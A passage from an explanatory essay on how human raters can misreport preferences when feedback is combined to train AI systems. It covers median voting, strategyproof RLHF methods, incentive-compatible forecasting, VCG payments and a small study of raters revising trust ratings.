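The diagnosis matters less if people can't gain much by lying. Suppose Ines wants 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 and her four colleagues all report 6. Exaggerating would help her if the system used the average, but if it uses the median, the result is 6 whether she reports 7 or 10. If her colleagues report 4, 5, 6 and 9 instead, the median is again 6 either way. She could lower it to 5 by reporting 3, but that would move it further from the 7 she wants.

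*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* gives a similar example for ratings of an AI system's answer. An evaluator thinks the answer deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. Reporting 0 instead of 3 lowers the average from 5 to 4 but leaves the median at 6.

The same paper warns that every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards a dishonest vote, as Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s. The median avoids this only when the options lie on a line and each person wants the result as close as possible to her own ideal. Keeping people ignorant of the rule or of each other's views might also reduce manipulation, but the paper notes that we often can't guarantee their ignorance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) likewise treats raters of AI answers as strategic once they understand how the system combines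 their ratings.

The median also doesn't stop people from voting more than once. With four extra accounts, Ines could outnumber her four colleagues and raise the median to 7.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study rules that never reward lying. They prove, for a model of AI systems, that each such rule amounts to offering every person a menu that depends only on the other people's reports, and then choosing her favourite item from it. The median also works this way. When Ines's colleagues report 4, 5, 6 and 9, her menu is every setting from 5 to 6. When they all report 6, it contains only 6.

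For a system that makes many different decisions, Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest reducing each person's preferences to a vote for one of two options in every decision. Exaggerating is then useless because the system ignores how strongly people feel. But the strength of a preference can matter. Suppose three employees prefer summaries without a list of deadlines by one point each, and two prefer summaries with the list by five points each. The majority wins and gains three points in total, while the other two lose ten.

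The median has the same disadvantage. If three people report 6 and two report 10, the median is 6 however much those two care. It is also less accurate than the average when everyone is honest. If people's answers follow a bell curve, the median of a large group needs about 57% more answers to be as precise as the average.

### The price of ruling out lies

A rater can gain by lying when AI answers differ in several ways. In an example with numbers from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), one rater cares only about detail and the other only about warmth. Answer A is worth half a point to each rater. Answer B is worth three quarters of a point to the first and nothing to the second. A system that maximizes the total picks A. But suppose the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail. A's warmth then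 appears to cancel the half point she gets from its detail, so A's total appears to be only half a point and the system picks B. She gains a quarter of a point and the other rater loses half a point.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic rater can make an existing training method perform almost arbitrarily badly. But with *k* raters, any method that never rewards lying achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/*k* of the possible total benefit. The proof of this limit uses Gibbard and Satterthwaite's result, which implies that such a method must either always follow the same rater or always choose between the same two options. The loss may be much smaller when raters mostly agree.

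They therefore propose a method that tolerates a small incentive to lie. It uses each rater's comparisons to estimate how much she values each feature of an answer, and takes the median across raters for each feature. To allow for errors in these estimates, it then picks the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic plausible values. The limit on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it.

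This guarantee holds only if the system can vary each feature independently, for example by making an answer warmer without making it less detailed. The choice between A and B wouldn't meet that condition. The method also collects all its comparisons in one batch, so no rater can use an early answer to influence a later round.

### When early reports affect later rounds

A rule that gives people no reason to misreport in a single round may give them one when an early report can improve their later choices. Suppose a company sets the level of detail in its summaries to the median report, then asks everyone who reported at least 7 out of 10 whether the summaries should include charts. Employees would have no reason to lie if either question were asked alone, but with both, an employee who wants 6 and cares about charts has a reason to report 7 so that she gets a say on charts.

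A similar problem arises when early reports determine how much weight a person gets later. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, model raters who state every week how likely one AI answer is to be better than another, and who want as much influence as possible over the whole period. If the system uses the median, only the rater in the middle has any influence, so everyone moves towards the same number, whatever they think. The median fails here because these raters care about having their own report chosen rather than about the result.

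Hao and Duan propose checking each report against customers' later experience and reducing a rater's weight according to her squared error. Suppose she thinks there is a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first answer. If she reports 70%, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 100%, it is 0.3. She therefore keeps more weight by being honest. But her influence also depends on the other raters' weights, which this calculation leaves out.

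Forecasters who compete for influence are harder to keep honest. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) presents methods that keep forecasters honest if they look only one round ahead. In the long run, these methods predict almost as well as the best single forecaster. According to *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (2024), the 2020 paper also showed that typical learning algorithms reward misreporting.

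*No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts* (Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi, 2025) extends such guarantees to forecasters who plan further ahead. For each past question, its method picks one forecaster at random and gives her a penalty point with a probability that rises from 50% if her forecast was perfect to 75% if it was as wrong as possible. The method then follows whoever has the fewest points. An honest forecast minimizes her expected error, and therefore her chance of a penalty, however many rounds remain. The randomness reduces accuracy, since a good forecaster can collect penalty points by bad luck.

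All these methods need an outcome that eventually shows who was right, which reports about one's own taste usually lack.

### Paying for honest answers

Payments can also make honesty worthwhile. Suppose an electricity grid needs one household to turn off its heating tonight. The discomfort would cost Maria $3, Tom $5 and Sam $8. The operator asks each of them for their cost, chooses the person who reports the lowest and pays them the second-lowest amount reported. If Maria is honest, she receives $5 and gains $2. If she claims $4, she still receives $5, and if she claims $6, Tom is chosen and she gains nothing. This is a simple case of the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, which pays each person the amount by which their participation reduces the others' costs.

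People often can't put a price on their discomfort, so *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2026) estimates it from their choices between pairs of options. The paper proves that if the operator asks all its questions first, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of questions.

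In the version with many rounds, the operator alternates between asking questions and using what it has learned. Answers don't affect the payments people receive while answering, and the periods between questions grow longer as the estimates improve. The upper limit on the average gain from lying is roughly inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes about eight times as many rounds.

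The proofs assume that costs follow a known formula with unknown weights, that people's random errors follow a known pattern, and that each person's costs stay the same across rounds. The last assumption excludes the real preference changes that a system with longitudinal data needs to detect. Landolt and colleagues leave changing costs as an open problem.

The tests of this method used only simulated households. After 1,000 questions each, the false answers tested gained a household at most 0.03 units, compared with 0.22 when the operator paid people their own estimated costs. Few real people would answer that many questions about their heating. The operator may also have to pay out more than it takes in, and Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical for AI feedback.

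*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) mentions older payment methods for subjective questions that have no outcome to check. One, output agreement, rewards people whose answers match. Someone with an unusual taste may earn more by giving the common answer, and someone who cares more about the result than the payment may lie anyway.

### Asking later why a view changed

A company could ask the person about a changed report before acting on it. With losses of 3 and 1, following and ignoring the report both have an expected loss of 0.75 when *p* is at the threshold. A perfectly informative answer would avoid that entire loss. When *p* is only 10%, following the report has an expected loss of 0.1, so asking would help little.

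The browser extension that Gebreegziabher and colleagues tested on eight people shows how this could work. It asks the user to rate a conversation with a chatbot, then waits for an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. When one arrives, it shows her the conversation again and asks whether it influenced her decision and whether she would now rate it differently.

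Over two weeks, the extension recorded 182 conversations, 71 of which received both ratings. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases and fell in 32 of them. The overall change was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045), and this is weak evidence because the researchers tested five kinds of rating on very few people. In interviews, participants said they had changed their minds after trying the advice, checking it elsewhere or thinking again about the original conversation.

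These reasons can help a company decide whether a change is real, but the extension doesn't determine which rating is correct. Gebreegziabher and colleagues couldn't fully separate better judgement from changed expectations, hindsight bias or the effect of being asked. The ratings had no effect on the chatbot, so the study doesn't show whether people would give honest reasons when they had something to gain.

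Follow-up questions also take time and can invade people's privacy. The extension keeps browsing histories on the user's computer and asks permission before sharing the relevant part, but three of the eight participants wanted more control over what they shared.

If a good reason makes a changed report count for more, strategists will learn to supply one. Here too, an independent researcher could ask for reasons and use them only to estimate how common each cause is. The researcher should also question people whose reports haven't changed. Otherwise the company would miss an employee who now wants 60 but keeps answering 50 because changed answers count for less.
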